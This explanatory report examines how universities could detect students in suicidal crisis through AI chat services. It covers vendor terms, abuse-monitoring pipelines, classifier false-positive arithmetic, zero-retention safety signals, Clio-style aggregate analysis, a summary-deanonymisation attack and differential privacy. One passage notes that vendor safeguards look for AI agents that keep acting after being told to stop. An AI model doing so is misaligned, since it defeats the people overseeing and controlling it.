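The rules for ChatGPT Edu are different. OpenAI "may run any business data" through classifiers, including Edu chats. This clause already appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Evaluating ChatGPT Enterprise for "Learn-a-Lot!"* (2024), a law firm's worksheet for nonprofits, so OpenAI had this right before CSU signed its first contract. ConductAtlas found the same wording in July 2026.

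The word "may" permits OpenAI to scan messages but doesn't oblige it to scan every one, to look for suicide risk in particular, or to act on the results. The only stated purpose is "to better understand how our services are used". A classifier that sorted chats into coursework, coding and personal advice would satisfy the term without making anyone safer.

OpenAI says the resulting labels contain none of the conversation, which is true in the sense that the label "possible suicide risk" doesn't quote the student. But if the label is attached to her account, it reveals something most people would consider more private than nearly anything else in the chat. ConductAtlas advises institutions to check both the contract and the technology to see how well OpenAI separates the labels from the text. The terms don't guarantee that a university will receive the labels, and none of the campus pledges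 in California, Colorado or North Carolina mentions receiving them.

The rules on human review are stricter for Edu than for some of OpenAI's other services. As quoted in the law firm's worksheet, they allow authorised OpenAI employees to open Enterprise and Edu conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover a user's conversations with explicit permission, or when the law requires it. According to ConductAtlas, the permitted reasons for the API platform also include investigating possible abuse, and outside contractors may have access.

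The Edu list does not include a student in danger. OpenAI could perhaps treat a suicide threat as an "incident", but the word more naturally describes outages and security breaches. OpenAI's description of trained staff assessing flagged conversations covers ChatGPT as a whole and does not mention Edu. It is therefore quite possible that a classifier would flag a CSU student's message and no person would ever read it. The privacy terms that make ChatGPT Edu attractive to universities may rule out human review, which OpenAI itself considers necessary for judging a flag properly.

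### Abuse monitoring on Microsoft Azure

Microsoft's Azure cloud service lets an institution build its own assistant on OpenAI's models. Microsoft runs the models and monitors their use, and OpenAI does not get the conversations.

Microsoft says its Azure monitoring works in stages. Classifiers first check prompts and answers for harmful content and rate its severity. Another program then looks for patterns in each customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and whether someone seems to be deliberately trying to bypass the safeguards. If the pattern looks bad enough, Microsoft may select a sample of the text for review. A language model normally reviews the sample, and Microsoft does not store the text for this review. When the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable, an authorised employee may read the sample. If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails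 the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

Microsoft lets its employees see only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve the access. Customers with very sensitive data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which removes human review and the storage that goes with it. An approved customer can check a setting in Azure to confirm that the storage is off. Automated review may continue, however, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

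Microsoft warns that without human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate", but it doesn't estimate by how much. Accuracy presumably falls mostly in ambiguous cases, which Azure would otherwise have passed to a person. OpenAI is trying to reduce this conflict between privacy and detection for business customers with a system called Private Safety Processing. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes it as a way to monitor for risky activity without retaining prompts.

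Azure's monitoring would be a poor way to find a student in danger, even with human review, because Microsoft designed it to find customers who break its rules. It gives the most weight to frequent, severe and deliberate misuse. A student who writes one despairing message, among the thousands a university's assistant handles that day, has done none of this. If Microsoft acted, it would email the university to say that someone had misused the service, and a dean might reasonably treat that as a disciplinary matter.

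### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if a vendor ran a good suicide-risk classifier on a campus and passed every flag to a person, most of the flags could be wrong because suicidal messages are rare.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its update in May 2026 did not give a newer figure. On a campus with 40,000 weekly users, 0.15% would be 60 people.

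If the classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, it would flag 54 of the 60 people and miss six. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 39,940, or about 399 people. Only 54 of the 453 people flagged, roughly one in eight, would be at risk. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each flag, the work would take about 75 hours a week, or two full-time jobs, and most of that time would go on people who were not planning suicide.

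The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Prevalence* is the share of people who are actually at risk. When it is very low, precision depends mostly on specificity, because even a tiny false-positive rate applies to a huge number of people who are not at risk.

| Assumed specificity | At-risk people flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
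|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 54 | 399 | 12% |
| 99.5% | 54 | 200 | 21% |
| 99.9% | 54 | 40 | 57% |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten false positives. A second check could have the same effect. If a reasoning model dismissed 90% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, about 51 people at risk and 40 others would remain flagged.

OpenAI makes the same point with a medical comparison. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

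The true rate on a campus could be quite different from 0.15%. OpenAI's figure covers ChatGPT users worldwide, and OpenAI describes it as an initial estimate of something hard to measure. The campus rate could be higher if students are more likely than other users to have suicidal thoughts, or lower if they keep such conversations on a personal account and use the university's for essays. At 99% specificity, about one flag in 23 would be correct if the rate were 0.05%, and almost one in three if it were 0.5%.

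The example also assumes that the classifier makes one decision about each person each week. In practice, it may judge every message, which gives it many more chances to be wrong. At CSU's average of four interactions a day, a user would send 28 messages a week. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, about a quarter of the harmless users, or nearly 10,000 people on this campus, would get at least one false flag every week. The true number would probably be lower because errors aren't independent. A student writing a thesis on suicide in Victorian novels will get many false flags, while others get none. If a vendor advertises "99% specificity", the institution should ask whether that means 99% of messages, conversations or people.

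Not every false positive is a waste of time. OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The 399 others could include students who are grieving or depressed, and a counsellor might be glad to talk to them, though they may not want to be contacted. A mistaken flag does little harm if it only adds a crisis number to the assistant's reply, but it does a great deal if it sends someone to the student's door.

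### Accuracy in published tests

The assumed figures of 90% and 99% are close to what developers of specialised classifiers report. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 messages. For suicide, the filter's sensitivity was 94.4% and its specificity 99.0%. Its precision was 87.5%, so seven in eight flags were correct, whereas most flags in the campus example were wrong.

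The difference comes almost entirely from the choice of messages. Roughly 7% of the messages in Verily's dataset were about suicide, nearly 50 times the rate in OpenAI's estimate. If the same filter were used on a campus where 0.15% of people were at risk, its precision would fall from 87.5% to about 12%. A buyer who saw only the higher figure would badly underestimate how many flags would be false.

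Two general-purpose safety filters did much worse in the same study, with specificities for self-harm of only 82.9% and 52.5%. On a campus of 40,000 users, the better of the two would wrongly flag almost 7,000 people. An institution therefore can't assume that an ordinary content filter will be suitable for detecting people in crisis, even if it works well enough for blocking offensive text.

Tests on real conversations are rarer, but Stamatis and colleagues audited 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash. Clinicians who did not know the automated results found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six of them. The language model judge had correctly flagged all six and wrongly flagged five others, for a specificity of 99.2%.

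That precision would not carry over to a university either. People use Ash to talk about their mental health, so about 1% of the Ash conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the judge checked one conversation from each of 40,000 campus users, and such conversations occurred at OpenAI's lower rate, only about 15% of its flags would be right. Six cases are also too few to establish the judge's sensitivity. The statistical range is 54% to 100%, so the judge could miss nearly half of such conversations in wider use.

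The audit used the judge, but during conversations Ash relied on a separate, faster classifier, which missed more cases. Across 20,000 conversations, the judge flagged 800, of which the classifier had caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier would have found only about 85% of the real cases among those the judge flagged.

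But in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed, Ash itself had given the user crisis information. This is the best argument for having both programs, since they don't necessarily fail on the same conversations. Still, in those 77 conversations the classifier raised no flag that could have alerted anyone else.

Several of the study's authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, although two come from universities. Ash is also a specialised product, quite different from ChatGPT Edu, which a student might use for help with an essay. None of these studies includes a comparable audit of an Edu workspace. A university that has promised not to read conversations could not easily run one, because clinicians would need to read a random sample of chats, including hundreds of harmless ones, to find out how many cases the classifier had missed.

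Accuracy figures are also only as reliable as the human judgements behind them. OpenAI found that its clinical experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's response was desirable. In *DistressBench*, clinicians agreed least often on whether a reply had recognised the crisis, doing so 75% of the time. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore be cases on which reasonable clinicians disagree.

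There is much less evidence about danger to other people. *DistressBench* and the Ash audit cover only suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did test conversations about harming others, and its 2026 update improved safe responses by 16% in long conversations, compared with 50% for suicide and self-harm. Those tests measured whether ChatGPT gave a safe reply, not whether a classifier would have flagged the user. Another gap concerns students who describe being abused, because their messages may contain neither a threat nor a wish to die.

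## Passing on a warning without the conversation

A program could warn someone that a student is in danger without passing on what she wrote. It would process her messages on a system where the vendor's employees cannot open them, and release only a *safety signal*, a short label giving the kind of danger and its apparent severity. For the Chico State student, the signal might be "self-harm, high". The recipient would not see what she had said about her family or her exams.

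Such a system might avoid the problem with ChatGPT Edu, where the terms that protect students' privacy may also stop anyone from checking a flag. AI companies have started to build such signals for business customers, although mainly to catch hackers. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective.

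### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI already ran automated checks for customers with zero data retention, but those checks assess each exchange separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what these checks can miss (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an honest engineer, but together they may point to an attack. A suicidal crisis can similarly build up over several chats.

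To connect the chats, somebody has to store them. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something from earlier. Anthropic, which makes Claude, at first chose to store the chats itself. In June 2026 it began keeping business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI chose instead to have the customer store the text, or at least control the keys to it.

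The customer's software sends a prompt to OpenAI, the model answers, and a classifier checks the exchange. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's cloud storage. According to Convective, which takes these details from OpenAI's guide for programmers, the record expires after 30 days and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy of it.

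OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also announced a second version, in which OpenAI stores the encrypted text but the customer controls the keys. A *key* is the secret number that software needs to decrypt text. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the customer's keys, and OpenAI's own key can't decrypt the record by itself. The customer has to trust OpenAI more than in the first version, because the company has the encrypted text.

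OpenAI's programs then review related exchanges together, which requires decrypting and processing the text, wherever it is. As *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out, a company's systems can process text that its employees can't see, so the privacy promise is about access by people.

If the programs find a risk, the customer gets a full alert and can investigate using its own records. OpenAI's staff get only the category and severity, which they use to decide whether to take action against the customer. A customer who thinks the alert is mistaken can appeal by showing OpenAI the text, but doesn't have to.

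OpenAI scans customers' submitted images and files for child sexual abuse material, which it has a legal duty to report. If the classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check, even if the customer has zero data retention. OpenAI describes this exception as covering images, not text, so a student who wrote that someone was abusing her would not trigger it.

### Who gets it, and what it looks for

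Private Safety Processing is for API customers whom OpenAI has approved. Axios reported that it was for "eligible enterprise and API customers" and excluded consumer ChatGPT plans. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its data rules for developers mention ChatGPT Edu. Edu workspaces store chats, so they aren't a zero-retention service. CSU's ChatGPT Edu conversations are therefore presumably outside the system, although a university could ask for something similar when it next negotiates a contract.

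Even a university that had the system could not count on it to detect a student in crisis. OpenAI's examples of what it detects are people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and AI agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop. Anthropic has since built a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen passwords or keys, according to the company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Neither company lists suicide among its examples.

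The time limits also suit a different purpose. A crisis that builds over a semester would outlast OpenAI's 30-day records. Anthropic's programs analyse a "rolling window" of traffic, but Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the company hasn't disclosed the window's length.

A university that builds its own assistant could generate its own warnings. OpenAI offers programmers a moderation classifier whose categories include self-harm. According to OpenAI's data rules, the classifier keeps no text. The university's software could send each message to the classifier and pass on only the label, but the university would have to choose the threshold for a warning and handle false positives itself.

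### A university that builds its own assistant

Suppose a university builds a study assistant on OpenAI's API and obtains zero data retention with Private Safety Processing. It tells students, "We do not read your conversations, and OpenAI does not keep them." The statement about OpenAI is right apart from the exception for images, but this arrangement requires the university to keep much more data itself.

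Students will expect to reopen yesterday's chat. OpenAI doesn't allow zero data retention for API functions that store whole conversations on its servers, so the university needs to store the chat history on its own systems. Private Safety Processing adds a second set of records, containing flagged exchanges and a sample of others. If a student deletes a chat from the assistant, the university must still keep any safety copy until the 30 days are up. With ChatGPT Edu, by contrast, a university that never downloads messages might hold no copies.

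Suppose the system also has a category for self-harm, and at two in the morning it flags one of the university's 40,000 users. OpenAI's employees see "self-harm, high" and the name of the university. They can't read the messages, and they may be unable to tell which student wrote them. The full alert goes to the university, which stores the student's messages itself.

Somebody at the university must then decide whether to open the conversations. Opening them would break the pledge as most students would understand it, but leaving them closed would mean ignoring a warning that the university had arranged to receive. The university could instead contact the student because of the label alone, without knowing whether she was in danger or writing an essay on Sylvia Plath.

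Having these records wouldn't in itself break the promise. But students would be right to object if the university had told them only that it doesn't read chats, and they then learned that it had an inbox for alerts about their conversations. To make the pledge accurate, the university would have to tell students about the inbox, who checks it and when that person may read a conversation.

A bank benefits from having its own staff investigate. Anthropic found that many of its customers wanted human review of flags, but by their own employees, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A student might prefer an outside reviewer, since she may worry much more about her dean learning that she is thinking of dropping out than about a stranger at OpenAI seeing it. These systems protect the customer's secrets from the vendor, but a student may also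 need protection from the customer, which in her case is the university.

Anthropic's system comes closer to what a university would need. It sends the customer a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor answers, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The conversations remain in the customer's cloud storage, and the customer decides who may open them. A university could send the alerts to its counselling centre and give another office the key to the conversations, so that no one person could both receive an alert and open the text. Few institutions would get this arrangement by default. Anthropic designed the alerts to feed into the software that security teams use to track attacks, so a network engineer would probably see them first.

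The university would also take on most of the work. OpenAI says customers who choose zero data retention are responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention moves the burden of investigating incidents but does not remove it. Pogorelec warned security chiefs that they would now have to assign staff to handle the alerts. A campus counselling centre may close at five, whereas a bank already has a team that handles such alerts overnight.

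### Why encrypted messaging is a poor model

Messaging services have faced a similar problem for years. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the participants' devices can decrypt a conversation, and the companies can't read the messages they deliver. To find abuse, they rely heavily on user reports and metadata. When someone reports a chat on WhatsApp, for example, the app sends the company recent messages from it. The company can also use metadata to notice an account that contacts hundreds of strangers in an hour.

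Neither method works well for a chatbot. A user report depends on a recipient who is alarmed or offended by a message, but here the recipient is a program, so the student would have to report herself. A university could make that easier by adding a button that sends the chat to a counsellor. The student would still decide whether to share it, but somebody planning to hurt another person would be unlikely to press the button.

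Metadata helps catch spammers because sending spam produces an unusual pattern of activity. But like Boulder's message counts, it doesn't show whether someone is in despair or facing a deadline.

A chatbot vendor can run a classifier on its own servers, because they already process readable text. An encrypted messaging service would have to put the classifier on people's phones. Apple announced a similar plan in 2021, in which iPhones would check photos for known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. It abandoned the plan the next year, after critics had warned that governments could force it to search for other things. A safety signal from a chatbot takes away less privacy than Apple's plan would have, because the conversation was never hidden from the vendor's machines. But governments could force chatbot vendors to search for other things too.

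### Errors that outsiders can't check

Customers have to take much of this on trust. When OpenAI announced its system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside the company could yet check the central claim that programs can trace patterns across conversations without any employee reading them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* added that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit or the criteria their programs use to judge something "unsafe".

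OpenAI has since produced the technical white paper it promised, and its data rules refer customers to an appendix for details of the encrypted logs. Outside engineers can look for weaknesses in a published design, but the design doesn't prove that OpenAI runs the system as described. A university also can't use it to work out how often the signals would be wrong about its own students.

Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with indirect indicators for a generation. He considers verification the hard part. Customers can do some of it themselves. If they manage their own keys and keep audit logs, they can see when a key was used, though not everything the software did with the text afterwards. They can also compare each alert with the conversation behind it and count the false positives.

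A bank can make that comparison because it never promised its employees that it wouldn't look at their work, but a university that has promised not to read conversations would have to break its promise or ask each student for permission.

### Signals that are too thin

A label may also give too little information to act on. With ten categories and three levels of severity, a system could send only 30 different signals. In the earlier campus example, only 54 of the 453 people flagged were at risk. If all 453 signals read "self-harm, high", a counsellor could not tell which people to call first.

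OpenAI's leaders seem to accept that labels aren't always enough. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published in September 2025, chief executive Sam Altman described plans to keep users' data private even from OpenAI's employees (Altman, 2025). He made an exception for the gravest risks, including threats to someone's life, which employees might still review. Private Safety Processing has no such exception for text, so a business customer's users would get more privacy than Altman proposed, but there would be less chance of someone at OpenAI stepping in.

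A more detailed signal could tell the counsellor whether the student mentioned a plan, whether the danger seemed immediate and whether it had appeared in earlier chats. Each detail would help the counsellor but also reveal more about the student, until the signal became a summary of the conversation. For example, telling the counsellor that a named student has a plan for tonight already reveals the most private thing she wrote.

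How much a signal must contain depends on what happens next. A label is probably enough for a message offering the student a call with a counsellor, but most people would want someone to read the conversation before police went to her room.

### Categories that can grow

A program that looks for cyberattacks could also look for cheating, drug use or plans for a protest. An employer might want it to identify employees who are thinking of leaving. Adding a category could be a small change to the software, and users would have no obvious way to notice it.

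The vendors have kept some freedom to change the rules. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its employees may then read exchanges that its classifiers have flagged. Anthropic's 30-day rule also imposed an exception on existing zero-retention contracts.

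This has some limits. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before it withdraws zero retention. Customers also receive the alerts, so they would probably notice if a new type began to arrive, and could complain or leave. A bank that objected would also have the money to resist.

Students have less protection, because the university itself might want the new category. A dean worried about cheating has reason to ask for it, and the vendor has little reason to refuse a paying customer. A university could reduce this risk by publishing the full list of categories and promising to tell students before it adds one. The student government could then object, but it would still have to trust the university and the vendor that the list was complete.

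## Monitoring groups instead of individuals

A university could find out that many of its students are in distress without finding out which ones. In *aggregate monitoring*, a program looks for patterns across many conversations, and people see results only for groups. A weekly report might show, without names or quotations, that about 600 students had written about panic over exams.

Usage statistics are much cruder, because Boulder's message counts measure how much people write but not what they write about. Screening individuals goes further than aggregate monitoring because each flag points to one conversation that somebody could follow up, while an aggregate report doesn't identify anyone for a counsellor to call.

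A university could commission such a report without breaking a promise that staff don't read conversations, but it could no longer tell students that their conversations "are not monitored".

### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model first answers a set of questions about each conversation in a sample, such as what the user asked for or which language they used. For open questions, it writes no more than two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. If a student asked for help with an email to her chemistry lecturer, the summary might be "The user asked for help explaining a missed exam after a panic attack."

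Another program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, much as a classifier does with a message. An algorithm called k-means then sorts summaries with similar numbers into groups, or *clusters*. An analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres among the summaries. It assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing.

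A larger model writes a title and description for each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so it can describe what sets the cluster apart. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one person can easily have 50 conversations. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to narrower topics.

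Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so cost is unlikely to stop a university.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test whether Clio identifies topics correctly, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

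They also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary omitted some of the topics. A student who mentions despair only briefly could therefore go uncounted, although the model usually kept the more harmful requests.

A model scored the privacy of each text from 1 (identifies one person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person or a specific group. About 1.5% of the summaries scored that low, and no final cluster description scored 3 or below. The scoring model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples the team had prepared, but a later study found that a similar check missed serious leaks.

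### Finding misuse and classifier errors

Clio can reveal misuse that nobody would notice in a single conversation. It found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude and to others that shared one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play.

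The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared the average rating for each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the disagreements revealed errors by the classifiers, which had wrongly flagged people asking for résumé advice and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing creatures' combat statistics. The classifiers had also often missed sexual content when the user asked for a translation.

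A university could ask for the same comparison for a suicide-risk classifier. It might find, for example, that the classifier regularly missed students who wrote in Spanish, and no one at the university would have to open their conversations.

### When results lead back to an account

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, employees see only the descriptions and sizes of clusters that have passed the privacy checks. When it uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Only "a small number of authorized staff" have access to these results, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Some of them may open flagged conversations. According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of the system, the company did not automatically penalise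 accounts based on Clio's results.

A safety run could therefore find an individual in danger. Claude rated conversations on a scale where potential self-harm gets 4 out of 5, "Likely needs review", and an explicit threat of violence gets 5. But once staff can trace a result to an account, they are screening individuals again, and the privacy tests described above don't apply. A university that buys an "aggregate" report should ask whether the vendor can trace results to accounts, because the same software can run with or without tracing.

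### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use its results. Anthropic (2026) reported that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. They wrote the questions, which Anthropic ran, and never saw any of the conversations.

The Oxford group is studying how people feel when they use Claude, which comes closest to what a counselling service would want to know. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were correlated in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing. These results are all correlations, so they don't show that Claude caused the feelings. They also don't show how many users were distressed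 or had come to depend on Claude.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives good reasons to be careful with any such study. The published accuracy figures come from tests on conversation topics, and the original paper did not validate Clio's judgements of users' emotional state. If the question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when there isn't any. Cluster descriptions also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster, so a cluster titled "students in severe distress" might contain many students who were merely tired of their coursework.

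Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so an apparent rise in distress from one month to the next could come from the clustering alone. It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to learn what each category contains.

### Whether the summaries leak

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

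Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a more worrying result in *CLIOPATRA*. They built their own copy of Clio and ran it on public chats mixed with 100 invented medical conversations. In their test, an outsider knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could tamper with the pool of conversations. The outsider then tried to learn the person's illness from the published summaries.

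With the most vulnerable set of models, the outsider could confidently name an illness in 65% of cases and was almost always right. With Claude models the share was 17%, and every answer was right. It fell to 2% in a pool of 100,000 conversations, even though the outsider now knew five symptoms. The automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed an illness and gave more than half of them the best possible score.

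Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it. It says such tampering is possible but too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because outsiders don't know in advance which weeks a study will cover. Annamalai and colleagues reply that users' privacy then depends on the attack being difficult. The attack would be much easier on a campus, where the pool of conversations is smaller, a weekly report covers predictable dates, and a roommate may know far more about a student than her age and one symptom.

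### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, however much they already know. An analysis is differentially private if any given result is almost as likely with a student's conversation in the data as without it. Someone who sees the result then can't tell with much confidence whether her conversation was included.

The formal condition is:

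Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the analysis, x and x′ are two sets of data that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.04, including the conversation can make a result at most about 4% more likely. If ε is 4, it can make the result up to about 55 times as likely. δ (delta) allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and is ideally zero.

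An analysis usually meets this condition by adding random noise to its counts. If 60 students wrote about suicide, the report might show 58 or 63. Noise also prevents readers from working out the exact size of a category that was hidden for being too small. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The report hides the high-frustration category, but without noise anyone can subtract and find that it contains exactly one conversation.

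*Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025), a paper from Google, applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. Urania adds noise when it places the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list prepared in advance. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise again, and gives only the most frequent ones to the model that writes the cluster's description. That model never receives the conversations, so it can't repeat private details from them.

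This protection made the results much less detailed. When Liu and colleagues moved from their weakest privacy setting to their strongest, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and Urania's coverage of the topics found by an unprotected system fell from 72% to 8%. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, so a university could not assume that distress would still appear in the results. Some descriptions were also wrong. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

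A small leak test measured how well a detector could tell whether one sensitive conversation was in a set of 100. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified copy of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. The difference is modest, and the test used an ε of 21, at which the formula alone guarantees almost no privacy. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues is stronger evidence for the approach. Even with a very weak ε of 25, only 15% to 51% of the outsider's confident answers were right against Urania, compared with 100% without it.

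Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations and kept ε at 0.04 or less, which is very strong protection. This was possible partly because they drew a random sample from a huge number of conversations, so any one conversation was unlikely to be included. A university that wants to count all its students would not have this advantage.

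Both Google studies protect each conversation separately, so a student who writes about her depression in 20 conversations has up to 20 times the ε and a far weaker guarantee. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, proposes a method that combines everything a user has written and caps that user's influence on the result. It also fixes the categories before processing the data, so that reports can be compared over time. A campus would need both features. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, and chatbot conversations may be harder to sort. *SHIP* (2026) also addresses the problem and considers five methods with a formal guarantee.

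### A campus of 40,000

Suppose 40,000 students use a university's assistant, and the university commissions a weekly report for its counselling service. A program assigns each student who wrote about a personal problem to the most serious category that applies. It counts students instead of conversations, adds noise with an ε of 0.5, and hides any noisy count below 50. The figures here are invented, including the rise before exams.

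| Students who wrote about | Week 6 | Week 10 | Week before exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic or exhaustion over coursework | 338 | 352 | 611 |
| Loneliness or trouble with roommates | 204 | 197 | 189 |
| Suicide, with explicit planning or intent | 58 | 61 | 63 |
| Abuse by a partner or relative | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

With this ε, about 95% of the published counts are within six of the true number. The jump from 352 to 611 is far too large to be noise, so the counselling service learns that many more students are struggling before exams. The change from 61 to 63 could easily be noise, so the service can't tell from it whether more students are suicidal.

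The suicide category appears in the report only because the campus is large. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of users a week would mean about 60 students here, just above the minimum. At a university with 30,000 users it would mean 45, and the category would usually be hidden. The category would also disappear if this university produced a separate report for each of its eight colleges, since each would have seven or eight such students. Panic over coursework would still appear in most colleges' reports, with an average of about 76 students in each college.

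The number of students who wrote about abuse is hidden every week, so it could be 20 or zero. A minimum group size hides the rarest problems, including some of the most serious.

The minimum also protects people less than it seems to when the count includes nearly everyone in the group. If 52 of the 55 residents of one hall wrote about panic, a report on that hall would meet the minimum but reveal something about nearly everyone who lives there. The university would need a rule about the size of the whole group as well as the number in each category. It would also need to limit the number of reports, because their ε values add up. A student who appears in 15 weekly reports has a total ε of 7.5 by the end of the semester, a level that guarantees her very little privacy.

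### Why the student in danger tonight stays invisible

Suppose one of the 40,000 students writes tonight that she is planning to kill herself. If 60 others have done so this week, she raises the true count to 61, but the noise will probably change the count by more than one. Even a report published within the hour would not name her, and an hourly report would have so few people in each category that it would hide almost everything.

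The designers can't fix this without giving up the guarantee. With an ε of 0.5, any published result can be at most 1.65 times as likely with her message as without it. Suppose a counsellor with no particular reason to worry about her puts her risk at the campus average of 0.15%. Her message could raise that estimate to at most about 0.25% through the report. A higher total might make the counsellor more worried about students in general, but nothing in the report could single her out.

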